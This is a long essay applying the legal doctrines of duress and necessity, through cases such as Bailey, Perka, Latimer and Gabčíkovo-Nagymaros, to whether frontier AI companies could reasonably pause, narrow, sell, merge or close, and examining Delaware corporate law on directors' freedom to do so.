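# Pausing, narrowing, selling, merging and closing as reasonable alternatives for frontier AI firms

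## What must be true before someone can say they had no reasonable alternative?

Criminal law and everyday morality both make allowances for people who do harm under pressure. Few people would blame a driver who helps bank robbers escape because one of them is holding a gun to her head. But one important limit is that these allowances cover only people who had no reasonable way out. If the driver could have locked the doors and left the robbers on the pavement, she would need to explain why she didn't.

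Some AI companies describe their own position in similar terms. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In May 2023 the heads of these three companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have continued to build more capable systems since. Developers say, among other reasons, that a company that stopped would run out of funds or leave the field to someone worse. Whether this excuses them depends a good deal on what else they could do. A developer could pause, narrow its business to less dangerous products, sell to or merge with a more careful company, or close.

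Lawyers have argued for centuries about when "I had no choice" counts, and their answers are more exact than most.

### Duress and necessity

Duress is the plea that one did wrong because of a threat so serious that nobody could expect a person of ordinary firmness to resist it. The driver with the gun at her head would plead duress. Necessity is the plea that one did wrong because it was the only way to avoid a serious, usually greater, harm. The usual example is a lost mountaineer who breaks into an empty cabin to avoid freezing to death. In *A Choice Among Values*, a history of the necessity defence, Berger (2002) follows the common practice of distinguishing the two by the source of the pressure, which is another person's wrongful threat in duress and circumstances in necessity.

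The same act can support a plea of duress or necessity. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court imagined a man who destroys a dike. He would plead duress if he did it because somebody threatened to kill him, and necessity if he did it to keep a flood off more valuable property. The Court noted that modern courts had blurred this distinction and saw no need to restore it, because both pleas are subject to a no-alternative condition. Each fails if the person had a reasonable, lawful way to refuse the crime and still avoid the harm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defenses -- Duress*, a page of guidance for prosecutors, gives much the same rule for prison escapes, where even an immediate threat of death does not excuse a prisoner who had a "reasonable and viable alternative".

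The condition is old. James Fitzjames Stephen, the Victorian jurist who drafted a criminal code for England in 1878, allowed a defence of necessity only where a person acted to avoid consequences "which could not otherwise be avoided". By 1883, as Berger recounts, Stephen had turned against legislating for necessity at all, because he feared that people would be "too ready to avail themselves of exceptions" that they thought fit their own case. The same worry arises when a company says it must continue a dangerous activity that it also depends on for revenue.

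### Three cases

*Bailey* shows that this condition can decide a case. On August 26, 1976, four prisoners escaped through a window of the District of Columbia jail. Federal authorities caught them between one month and three and a half months later. Three of the men were tried together. They said that inmates, and sometimes guards, set fire to trash and bedding, and that the guards let the fires burn out while smoke hung in the cellblock. Two of the men testified that guards had beaten them and threatened to kill them. Another, Ralph Walker, tried to show that he had epilepsy and that the jail had treated it badly. After five days of this evidence, the judge told the jury to disregard it because none of the men had turned himself in after escaping. The jury convicted all three, and another jury convicted the fourth man. An appeals court ordered new trials, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed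 that decision by six votes to two.

The majority left open whether conditions in the jail could have excused climbing out of the window. Even if they could, those conditions no longer threatened the prisoners once they were out, so they needed a separate reason for staying away. The Court required evidence of a genuine effort to surrender as soon as the pressure had lost its force, and the prisoners had little. One man said that his "people" had tried to reach the authorities and never got hold of anybody. Walker said that he had called the FBI three times and talked to an agent whose name he could not remember, but the agent assigned to his escape testified that he had never heard of any such call. All three also claimed that the FBI had threatened to kill them on recapture, which, if true, would have made surrender dangerous. The Court still found their evidence insufficient. It was prepared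 to let a jury consider the plea of a prisoner who runs from a burning jail, since he "is not to be hanged because he would not stay to be burnt". But on the Court's reasoning, even that prisoner would have to turn himself in once he was clear of the fire.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984) concerned a ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska. After mechanical trouble and bad weather, the ship made for the Canadian coast and ran aground. The captain feared that it would capsize and ordered the crew to unload the cargo. Prosecutors charged the smugglers with importing marijuana into Canada and possessing it for trafficking. The men pleaded necessity, arguing that they had been bound for Alaska and that only the emergency had brought them ashore. A jury acquitted them, but an appeal court set the acquittal aside because the trial judge had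 stopped the prosecution from bringing further evidence about the ship's condition. The Supreme Court agreed that there must be a new trial.

The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Perka* that the men's smuggling did not bar them from pleading necessity. It also held that the trial judge had misdirected the jury on the defence by failing to address whether the crew had any reasonable legal alternative to what they did. The Court sent the case back without acquitting or convicting the men. Possible alternatives included radioing for help, or taking the crew ashore and leaving the cargo on board, and a jury would have to judge whether the storm had made them hopeless. After *Perka*, nobody may accept a plea of necessity without examining whether such alternatives existed.

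In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Latimer* (2001), the alternatives were easy to see. Robert Latimer's twelve-year-old daughter, Tracy, had severe cerebral palsy. She could not move on her own, had five or six seizures a day, and seemed to be in a great deal of pain. Her parents fed her with a spoon, and she was losing weight. A feeding tube would have improved her nutrition and might have let doctors give her stronger pain relief, but her parents had turned it down. According to Quimbee's *Latimer v. The Queen*, a case summary for law students, they had also considered a group home and decided against it. In 1993, Latimer learned that Tracy's doctors wanted to operate again, which he regarded as mutilation. He then killed her by piping exhaust into the cab of his pickup truck.

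At Latimer's second trial, the judge did not let the jury consider necessity. The jury convicted him of second-degree murder and recommended that he become eligible for parole after one year. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison and a year on probation. An appeal court replaced this with the mandatory sentence of life in prison with no parole for ten years, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the conviction and that sentence.

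Under the Court's test, Latimer had to show that he faced imminent danger, that he had no reasonable legal alternative, and that the harm he did was proportionate to the harm he avoided. The Court found no "air of reality" to his claim on any of these requirements. It held that he could have struggled on, helping Tracy to live and minimizing her pain, or let an institution do so. The Council of Canadians with Disabilities (2001), which intervened in the appeal, drew attention to the Court's remark that her health might have improved if the Latimers had not rejected a feeding tube.

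*Latimer* adds to the American formula. In *Bailey*, the alternative had to let the person avoid the threatened harm. In *Latimer*, the judges counted struggling on as a reasonable alternative, even though it would not have ended Tracy's pain and they called the family's situation unquestionably difficult. So a lawful course can qualify even if it leaves part of the trouble in place and is very hard on the person who takes it, though how much hardship is too much is a difficult question. It did not help Latimer that he had already considered and rejected the feeding tube, because disliking an option does not make it unavailable.

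### What "no choice" means

None of these people literally lacked a choice. The majority in *Perka* came close to saying that the mountaineer did, reasoning that his decision to break into the cabin was no true choice because "normal human instincts" had compelled it. Galloway's *Necessity as a Justification*, a 1986 critique of the judgment, calls this a fiction, because people can restrain their instincts and the law often expects them to. We let the mountaineer off because nobody thinks he should have restrained this one. Galloway contrasts him with a man who blows up a city because somebody has threatened to break his finger. That man is also under pressure, but we condemn him because we expect people to withstand a threat of that size when so much is at stake.

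Berger makes a similar point about a thief who steals because her family is starving. If she remembers that the law forbids stealing and then decides that the food matters more, she has obviously made a choice. Klineberg (2002), a law thesis at the University of British Columbia, concludes that such people go free because of the value of what they chose, measured against their other options. These writers disagree with the Canadian court about how to classify the defence, but they seem clearly right that the thief makes a choice. When a company says "we have no choice", then, it always has other options, and it means that they are too bad for anyone to demand.

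A person facing a threat can comply, bear the loss by refusing and accepting whatever follows, or find a third option that avoids both the wrong and the threatened harm. The third option is sometimes heroic, as Klineberg treats it, but often it is as simple as a telephone call. The U.S. Supreme Court cited a 1949 case in which a defendant who acted under a threat of death to relatives lost the defence of duress after passing up an opportunity to contact the police.

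Calling the police is a reasonable alternative, however, only if they can protect the people under threat. Klineberg opens with the case of Marijana Ruzic, a young woman in Belgrade in 1994. A member of a criminal organisation burned her with a cigarette lighter, stuck her with a needle and threatened her mother, then strapped heroin to her body and sent her to Toronto. Belgrade had police, but people there had little confidence that the authorities would protect them. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld Ruzic's acquittal in 2001.

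### The same condition, two different demands

What counts as an alternative depends on which plea a person is making. If the man at the dike is breaking it because someone will kill him otherwise, having a fast car would defeat his plea of duress, because he could escape without breaking the dike. If he is breaking it to send the water away from a town, the car would not defeat his plea of necessity, because the town would flood if he drove away. A prosecutor would have to point to something that would have kept the water out of the town, such as a sluice gate or a few hundred sandbags.

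So under duress an alternative has to let the agent escape the threat, while under necessity it has to prevent the greater harm. The agent's own safety matters under necessity only if losing it is the harm to be prevented. This difference is easy to miss when someone feels both kinds of pressure at once, as AI developers say they do.

Frontier AI firms argue that they would fail if they stopped making new models. Frontier models are expensive to train, and customers move quickly to whichever is best, so a company that stopped would lose its customers, then its investors, and then its ability to pay for staff and computing. This argument resembles a plea of duress, since the firms say that something bad will happen to them unless they continue. It would fail as a legal defense because duress traditionally requires an unlawful threat of imminent death or serious injury, and an investor who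 declines to put in more money makes no such threat.

The protective plea appeals to the harm that other people would suffer. A company argues that if it stops, the technology will still be built, by developers who are less careful or who answer to an authoritarian government, so the public is safer with the company in the race. This is an argument from necessity, in which the greater harm to be avoided is a worse developer winning. Whether that harm is real, and whether one company's staying in the race prevents it, must be argued from the evidence.

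The two pleas also differ in whether they admit wrongdoing. Someone who makes the financial plea admits the conduct was wrong but asks to be excused because others in the same position would have done the same. Someone who makes the protective plea claims to have done the right thing. Lawyers call that a justification, and they disagree about whether necessity can ever be one. The majority in *Perka v The Queen* allowed it only as an excuse. Berger and Galloway both argue that this is too narrow, since a starving hiker who takes a can of food from an abandoned shack seems to have done nothing wrong. Justice Bertha Wilson, writing separately in *Perka*, would have accepted necessity as a justification only where the act fulfilled a duty that the law recognises. No law obliges a company to reach powerful AI before its rivals do, so on her view the protective plea would fail whatever the rivals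 were doing.

OpenAI has come closest to pleading financial necessity. When it set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and people. In December 2024, while arguing for another change of structure, it wrote that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined. Both times it was describing what it costs to stay at the frontier. It did not claim that it would collapse if it left, though a company that has raised money by promising better models can easily move from the first claim to the second.

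Anthropic states the protective plea most clearly. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others who care less. Unusually, the company both acknowledges there that competition and limits of time and resources shape how it works and takes full responsibility regardless. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made the version of the plea that concerns authoritarian governments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should secure a clear lead in powerful AI, and OpenAI urged the US government in March 2025 to ensure that American-led AI prevails over China's.

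No developer has pleaded either of these in court, and it is hard to see when one would have, since training a frontier model is not in itself a crime. The courts' condition is still useful as a moral test because it replaces a vague complaint about pressure with a question that evidence can answer, which is whether the company had a reasonable lawful alternative. The test applies to developers who accept that their systems expose people to serious danger and carry on anyway. A developer who believes that its systems pose no such danger has nothing to excuse, and should say so.

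Two court practices carry over well to AI firms. A defendant who pleads necessity must offer some evidence before a jury will consider the plea; in Canada, according to a judgment of the Nova Scotia Courts, the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A moral argument about a company doesn't need that standard of proof, but it is fair to expect a firm that says it had no alternative to show which alternatives it examined. In *Bailey*, the Court also treated escape as a continuing offence that needed an excuse for as long as it lasted. Frontier development also goes on for years, so a company that had to train one model to survive still needs an excuse for training the next. If the money comes in or the rival falls behind, the company has to ask again whether it can stop.

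### The five alternatives

The courses that a frontier developer might take instead are these:

- To pause is to stop, for a time, some or all training, internal use or release of frontier models.
- Narrowing means giving up frontier training for good while continuing to sell existing, smaller or specialised systems.
- Selling, as an alternative to doing the harm, means handing the company or its technology to a safer owner, one who would run it at lower risk to the public than the present owner does.
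- Merging means combining with another developer into a single company, where that partner is also a safer owner.
- Closing, or winding down, means ending the business in an orderly way, paying its debts and distributing or destroying its assets.

Selling to a careless buyer might rescue the shareholders and so answer the developer's financial plea, but it would not answer the plea that the developer is protecting the public. Closing is very nearly the outcome that the financial plea describes as the threat, so the company would be accepting the loss rather than avoiding it, even if the staff find other jobs and the investors get some of their money back. A developer who makes both pleas can also switch between them, objecting to a sale on behalf of the public and to closure on behalf of the investors. Each objection may be sound. But if someone has shown that closing would keep the public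 safer, the developer can't answer by pointing to the investors' losses unless it is prepared to argue that their money justifies the risk to everyone else.

The two pleas also depend on whether the danger was imminent, whether the harm done was in proportion to the harm avoided, and whether the person got into the predicament through some earlier fault. Schwartz, in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, gives a version of the necessity test for American defendants with four elements: the defendant chose the lesser evil, faced an imminent harm, reasonably expected the act to prevent it, and had no legal alternative. A developer with no alternative could still fail on one of the other conditions.

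## How costly can an alternative be and still be reasonable?

Most alternatives to building would cost a frontier developer money, and some would cost a great deal. If there were no limit on the hardship a reasonable option could involve, almost nobody could plead that they had no alternative, since people can nearly always refuse and take the consequences, but if any hardship made an option unreasonable, almost anybody could plead it. Lawyers have set this limit differently for governments, people accused of crimes and companies that want to get out of a contract.

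### Governments

Governments face the strictest rule. A state that breaks a treaty can plead necessity under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The plea works only if breaking the obligation was the "only way" to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and if doing so did not seriously impair an essential interest of another state. In its commentary, the Commission, an expert body that codifies international law, excludes the plea wherever other lawful means exist, "even if they may be more costly or less convenient". A state also has to consider what it could achieve with others. If it is worried about a fishery, for example, it may have to work through the regional agency that manages the fish.

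The leading case concerns dams on the Danube. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of locks that would produce electricity, improve navigation and protect against floods. In 1989 Hungary suspended its share of the work, and later abandoned it. It argued that the dam at Nagymaros would erode the riverbed and endanger Budapest's drinking water, and it called this a state of ecological necessity. (Hungary was pleading necessity for stopping, where AI developers plead it for carrying on, but the test is the same.)

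The International Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). It readily accepted that a country's natural environment is an essential interest, but found that the dangers were too uncertain in 1989 to count as an imminent peril, and that Hungary had other ways of dealing with them. Hungary could have regularly tipped gravel into the river below the dam, or treated the river water before supplying it to Budapest. The Court acknowledged that these measures would have cost more, but said this was "not determinative".

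The rule's scope is less clear than the Commission's wording suggests. Calling a cost "not determinative" is weaker than calling it irrelevant, and the Court was discussing gravel and water treatment, which most governments can afford. It did not have to decide whether a remedy that would have bankrupted Hungary would also have counted as an alternative.

Later tribunals disagreed about a much more expensive emergency. After Argentina's economy collapsed around 2001, foreign investors in its gas industry claimed that its emergency measures had broken an investment treaty with the United States. In 2005 the arbitrators in a claim by CMS Gas Transmission relied on the Commission's phrase about cost and held that the measures "were not the only steps available". In 2006 the arbitrators in LG&E Energy's claim held that Argentina had been in a state of necessity from December 2001 to April 2003,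 and excused it for that period. A strict rule about cost evidently doesn't settle a case if arbitrators cannot agree on what the options were.

The CMS tribunal explained that the rule is strict because loose conditions would let any state use necessity to get out of its obligations. States also have ministries, advisers and usually some time to plan, so it is not unfair to expect them to look hard for another way.

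### People accused of crimes

Criminal courts are a little more lenient, because they are usually judging one frightened person. In *Latimer*, the case of a father who killed his disabled daughter, the Supreme Court of Canada called for a "realistic appreciation" of the options and said the accused need not have reached "the last resort imaginable". He must, however, have honestly believed, on reasonable grounds, that he had no alternative. A court judges those grounds in light of his circumstances and any personal characteristics that legitimately affect what people can expect of him. He is therefore not blamed for overlooking a way out that nobody in his position would have seen, but he is blamed for overlooking an obvious one, even if his belief was sincere.

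In *R. v. Ryan* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a defence of duress by Nicole Ryan, whose violent and controlling husband had threatened to kill her and their daughter. She agreed to pay a man $25,000 to kill her husband, and gave $2,000, an address and a photograph to the man, who turned out to be an undercover police officer. The trial judge acquitted her on the ground of duress, and an appeal court agreed. The Supreme Court held that duress was not available to her, because her husband had not made his threats to force her to commit a crime. But it stopped the proceedings permanently rather than put her through another trial, because the abuse and the litigation had taken an enormous toll on her, the law had been unclear, and the prosecution had changed its position between the trial and the appeal.

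The Supreme Court of Canada used the case to restate the law of duress, and two of the conditions bear on how burdensome a reasonable alternative can be. The accused must have had no "safe avenue of escape", judged by what a reasonable person with the same characteristics and experience would have concluded in the same situation. The crime must also have been proportionate to the threat. The harm threatened must be at least as great as the harm done, and the accused must have shown normal resistance to the threat. Someone who inflicts a minor injury to avoid an equally minor one might satisfy the comparison of harms but still have no defence, because we expect people to resist minor threats.

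These conditions are separate. An escape that would probably get the accused killed is not safe, so not taking it doesn't count against her. But even someone with no safe escape may have to resist a threat if it is small enough.

### Companies under commercial pressure

Contract law is the most lenient of the three. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 1981, allows a party to cancel a contract for duress if the other side got its agreement through an improper threat that left the party "no reasonable alternative" (section 175). The standard is meant to be practical, so a victim who could have gone to court instead can still cancel if the court's remedy would have come too late to help.

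*Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971) shows how sympathetic a court can be to a company under this kind of rule. Loral made radar sets for the US Navy and bought gear parts from Austin. In 1966 Austin threatened to stop deliveries unless Loral paid higher prices and gave it a second order. Loral asked the other manufacturers on its approved list, found none that could deliver in time, gave in, and later went to court to get the extra money back. It could lawfully have refused, missed its deadlines and sued Austin for breach of contract, but it would have been liable to the Navy for late delivery and might have lost its most important customer. New York's highest court ruled that Loral had acted under economic duress.

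Loral's case is probably the best precedent a struggling AI company could hope for, since the court accepted that commercial pressure alone can leave a business with no reasonable alternative. But Loral was asking for its own money back from the company that had threatened it, and nobody else stood to be hurt. If Loral had instead met its deadline by fitting gears it knew would fail at sea, the pressure would have been the same, but no court would have excused it for endangering the sailors.

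A developer whose systems put the public at risk is like the Loral that ships bad gears, so it should have to meet at least the standard of the criminal law, under which a realistic option counts even if it is hard to take. There is also a good case for holding it to something near the standard for states. Like a government, a large company has lawyers, forecasts and months to compare its options, and it has an obvious interest in finding that none of them is reasonable.

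### Forced to take a dangerous job

Philosophers have faced the same problem when arguing about whether poor people choose their work freely. Suppose a man can either strip asbestos without proper equipment or live in poverty. If he takes the job without anyone ordering him to, is he forced to take it?

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher who wrote about hazardous work in the 1980s, thought that poverty could force a man to take a hazardous job. On his account, a person is forced to do something when he has no reasonable or acceptable alternative, even if he has other alternatives. The man can refuse the job, but if he is poor enough, refusing is not an acceptable alternative, and the employer can't answer that the man was free to walk away.

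In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), Serena Olsaretti argues that a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because the alternatives are unacceptable. Suppose a worker would be poor if he refused a job stripping asbestos, but he likes the work and would turn down a safe job at the same wage. He takes the job voluntarily, because avoiding poverty is not his reason for taking it. Olsaretti also wants the standard of acceptability to be objective. A millionaire who cannot bear the thought of selling his yacht still has an acceptable alternative in selling it.

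Under Cohen's test, an AI company must show how bad its other options were. Under Olsaretti's test, it must also show that it kept building because those options were bad. If the founders would have trained the next model anyway, because the work excites them or they expect to become very rich, they did it voluntarily, even if stopping would have ruined them. Most people's motives are mixed, and outsiders can't easily see them. But a company that asks for sympathy because it was under pressure ought to be able to say what it would do if the pressure lifted.

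Neither test is enough to excuse a company, because the asbestos worker mainly risks his own lungs. If the job instead required him to dump asbestos beside a school, his poverty would be just as bad, so Cohen would still have to say that he is forced to take it. Yet many people who wouldn't blame him for taking the original job would expect him to refuse this one. We can ask someone to accept an alternative that is an unacceptable way to live when the other course would poison children.

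### Finding another way, or taking the loss

A person can avoid doing wrong either by finding a third option that also avoids the threatened harm or by bearing the loss. These two alternatives are easy to confuse when we ask whether the person "had an alternative".

The laws described above mostly separate protecting an interest by other means from giving it up. Treating the river water was a third option for Hungary because Budapest would still have had drinking water, and under Article 25 a state must take such an option even if it is very expensive. Letting Budapest go thirsty would not have counted as an alternative, because the article concerns means of safeguarding an interest. Whether a state must sacrifice its own interest falls under the separate condition that compares it with the interests of others. *Ryan* makes the same separation, with safe escape in one condition and normal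 resistance in another. *Latimer* makes it less clearly. The Supreme Court of Canada discussed the duty to "bear the harm" under proportionality, but it also listed struggling on, which was a way of bearing the loss, among Latimer's alternatives.

A critic who points out that the firm could close has not refuted its claim that it had no way to avoid failing, because closing means accepting that failure. The critic also has to argue that the firm should have been prepared to accept that loss.

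A pause, a move to narrower products or a sale may be different from closing. If the firm could pause for six months and still have enough cash and customers to continue, it could have avoided the outcome it said it feared. The financial plea then fails, and we don't need to decide how much hardship a company should be expected to bear. If the pause would put the firm out of business, it amounts to closing more slowly.

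*Latimer* offers no formula for how much firmness we can demand from people who must either suffer a harm or break the law. The judges drew on the American criminal lawyer George Fletcher, who held that there is a threshold at which a person must suffer the harm, and that finding it is a matter of moral judgment. An example of Kant's, which Berger discusses, shows how high the threshold can be. A drowning man pushes another man off a plank that will hold only one of them. Kant thought that the law should not punish him, but that he could still be condemned. Perhaps morality can ask people to accept losses that no court would punish them for refusing. The owners of a failing company face much smaller losses than the drowning man. They stand to lose money, status and work that they care about, and most people can be expected to give those up before they put strangers in danger of death. How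 much weight the survival of the company itself deserves is a separate question.

### Is it only a difference of degree?

One might reply that pausing and closing differ only in degree. A developer might lose a few customers in a one-month pause, half of them in a six-month pause and all of them in a two-year pause, and there is no week in which pausing turns into closing. The firm can also change which pauses count as alternatives by describing the threat differently. A pause that it would survive is a third option if it fears bankruptcy, but the same pause may bring about the threatened harm if it fears losing its place at the frontier.

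The distinction is useful even though the costs rise gradually. A company's finance director can usually say whether it could pay its staff next year if it stopped training models now. When she can't, we can weigh bankruptcy by how likely it is. A firm that pauses with a one-in-five chance of going bankrupt is accepting much less than a firm that pauses knowing it will.

Describing the threat differently doesn't help the firm either. Bankruptcy is a serious harm, but a company has several ways of avoiding it. Losing first place is much harder to avoid if the company stops, but it is a much smaller harm that most companies in most industries live with. The firm will therefore have trouble describing a threat that is both grave and leaves it few alternatives. It must not cite bankruptcy to show how bad the threat is and then cite loss of the lead to show that it had few other options.

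### Costs that people bring on themselves

An alternative may be burdensome because of what the person did earlier. Article 25 bars a state from pleading necessity if it contributed to the situation. According to the United Nations text, the contribution must be substantial and "not merely incidental or peripheral". This rule also counted against Hungary, which asked to slow the work down in 1983, mainly for economic reasons, then asked to speed it up in 1989 and stopped work three months later. The International Court of Justice concluded that even if a state of necessity had existed, Hungary had helped to bring it about and could not rely on it.

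Criminal law has similar rules. In *Latimer*, the Supreme Court of Canada said that a person cannot reasonably claim immediate peril if he clearly should have foreseen and avoided the situation. Under *Ryan*, people lose the defence of duress if they joined a criminal group knowing that its members might coerce them. Berger recounts that Lord Macaulay, who drafted a penal code for India in the nineteenth century, justified strictness on the ground that punishment may well stop a man from exposing himself to temptation, even if it may not stop him from giving in once he faces it.

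The same reasoning applies to a developer that borrows heavily to build data centres on the promise that its models will keep improving. Each new loan makes a pause more expensive. If we counted that expense in full, a company could strengthen its case against pausing by borrowing more, and the most reckless developer would have the strongest case. A company that took on debt knowing that it might one day have to stop therefore has a weaker claim that stopping costs too much, although the debts are real and may hurt employees who had no say in them.

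### Four questions

These points can be put as four questions to ask about any option:

1. Is it open to the firm?
2. Does it end the firm's own part in the danger?
3. Does it avoid the threatened harm, or accept it?
4. Is its cost one that can be asked of those who would otherwise endanger others?

To take a simpler business than a frontier AI firm, suppose a chemical plant makes a profit of $5 million a year and releases a vapour that will cause about two cancer deaths a year in the neighbouring town. The owner admits this but says the plant would go under if he tried to do anything about it. He could install a filter, sell the plant or close it.

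The filter would catch nearly all of the vapour. It costs $15 million, which a bank is willing to lend over ten years. The repayments would be about $2 million a year, leaving the plant with an annual profit of $3 million. The filter is therefore a third option, since it lets the owner avoid the failure he says he fears. Its cost falls on the people who have been making money from the vapour, which seems entirely fair. If the plant made only $1 million a year, the repayments would put it out of business, and installing the filter would be another way of accepting failure.

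Next, suppose a larger company offers to buy the plant. If the buyer will sign a contract to install the filter, a sale would end the danger and leave the owner with the sale price instead of a bankrupt business. He might get less than he hoped for, but that wouldn't justify letting people die. If the buyer intends to run the plant as it is, the owner will no longer be releasing the vapour himself, but he will have been paid for passing the danger on, and the town will be no safer.

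He can close the plant whatever the bank and the buyer decide. Closing ends the danger completely once he has emptied and cleaned the tanks. But he then takes the loss he was trying to avoid, and 150 workers lose their jobs along with him. Whether we can ask this of him depends mostly on what the vapour does. If it only smelled bad on hot days, demanding that he close would be harsh. If the plant made the chlorine for the region's drinking water, closing it overnight might kill more people than the vapour does, and he would have to help find another supplier first.

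While the loan is available, the owner's excuse fails because he could install the filter, so we don't need to decide whether he should have closed. If the bank refuses and no careful buyer appears, closing is the only alternative left. He can then truthfully say that he can't save the business without harming the town, but he still has to justify keeping it open when that kills two people a year.

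## Are directors legally free to halt, sell or dissolve an AI company?

The owner of the chemical plant could close it whenever he liked because it belonged to him. The directors of an AI company manage other people's money, and many people believe the law therefore requires them to maximize profit. If it did, a board could not stop training frontier models however dangerous it thought them, and the firm could not pause, sell or close.

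Directors are mostly free to do these things. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are Delaware corporations, like most large American companies. Delaware law lets directors pause the company's work without asking investors, and lets them sell or dissolve the company if holders of a majority of the votes agree. The law restricts directors of an ordinary corporation if they announce that they will no longer pursue profit or want to sell to a low bidder, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen a legal form that loosens those restrictions.

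### Pausing is a business decision

Shareholders in a Delaware corporation elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental changes. The board decides nearly everything else, so it can cancel a training run, hold back a finished model or drop a product without asking shareholders.

Courts rarely second-guess such decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues has to overcome that presumption, for example by showing that the directors stood to gain personally. If she can't, the judge will not evaluate whether the decision was wise.

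The rule protects some odd decisions. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois case, a minority shareholder in the Chicago Cubs sued because the club refused to install floodlights, although every other major-league team played at night. He alleged that Philip Wrigley, who controlled the club, believed baseball was a daytime sport and worried about how night games would affect the neighbourhood. The court dismissed the suit, noting that a decline in the neighbourhood might hurt the club.

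An AI developer would have much better reasons to give. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has told investors the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A board that paused to avoid an uninsurable liability would be acting for a conventional financial reason.

Delaware law can even push directors towards caution. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. He alleged that the board had no system for keeping itself informed about food safety. By the same reasoning, an AI company's directors can hardly ignore a product that the company itself describes as a possible catastrophe.

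### What an ordinary company may not say

*Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, describes directors' traditional duty as maximising shareholder value. People usually cite *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) for this.

Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website that ran most of its classified ads for free. After eBay, which owned 28.4% of the company, started a competing site, the two men adopted several defensive measures. One was a "poison pill" that would have made it ruinously expensive for eBay to buy more shares or sell its stake as a block. They defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-spirited culture after their deaths. The Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled it. The judge said that because the directors had chosen a for-profit form, they had to "promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders".

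The judge did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and its owners went on giving most of them away. But they could not use the company's powers against another shareholder to serve a policy that openly rejected shareholder value. An ordinary AI company could therefore pause because it feared lawsuits, regulation or the loss of its customers' trust. Its legal position would be weaker if its directors said they were sacrificing the shareholders for the sake of humanity. So a good deal depends on what the directors write in the minutes, which is not very satisfying, but it also means that the law seldom prevents the pause itself.

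Directors of an ordinary company cannot justify halting, selling or dissolving it by citing the harm it might do to shareholders' other investments. Most large investors hold diversified portfolios, so a catastrophe caused by one firm would cost them far more than that firm's profits. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the directors should therefore protect investors' whole portfolios from the harm that Meta did. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, holding that directors serve shareholders as investors in that one company.

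### Public benefit corporations

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013 for businesses that want to pursue a public purpose alongside profit. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. The judge's criticism of craigslist, that its owners had chosen a corporate form with no room for their ideals, would not apply to a public benefit corporation.

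Section 365 also protects directors who strike the balance in a way that shareholders dislike. Directors satisfy their duties if they are informed and disinterested, and if their decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. According to Nolan, Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A judge would struggle to find that no sensible person who believed this could vote to pause the company's work, or even to close the company. The directors would still have to examine the company's accounts before dissolving it, and give some weight to investors' financial interests.

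The same statute leaves these directors free to stop but makes it hard for anyone to force them to. They owe no duty to the people whom the company endangers, so those people cannot sue under section 365. Only shareholders can enforce the balancing requirement, and they need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $83 that Anthropic charged for its shares in November 2026, $2 million buys about 24,000 of them, so plenty of investment funds could bring a case. They would then have to argue that no person of sound judgment would have made the directors' decision.

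### Selling and dissolving take a vote

To sell all or substantially all of its assets, a company needs a board resolution and the approval of a majority of the outstanding voting stock, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Section 271 of the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter requires at least 20 days' notice of the shareholder meeting. If the charter gives some shares more votes than others, the majority is measured in votes rather than shares. Mergers generally need the same approvals.

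According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, courts decide whether a sale covers "substantially all" of a company's assets by asking whether the assets are "quantitatively vital" to the company and whether selling them is out of the ordinary and substantially affects its existence and purpose. In 2004 the newspaper group Hollinger International sold London's *Daily Telegraph* and its sister titles, which made up about half the business, and the Court of Chancery held that no shareholder vote was necessary. An AI developer could probably sell a consumer app on the board's authority alone. If it sold its models, transferred its research staff to the buyer and had little left, it would need a vote.

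Under section 275, dissolution requires approval by a majority of the whole board and then by a majority of the outstanding voting stock. Shareholders can dissolve the company without the board's approval only if all of them consent in writing, which is practically impossible in a listed company. A dissolved company continues to exist for three years, or longer if the court directs, so that it can fight lawsuits, pay its debts and distribute whatever is left, but it may not carry on its old business.

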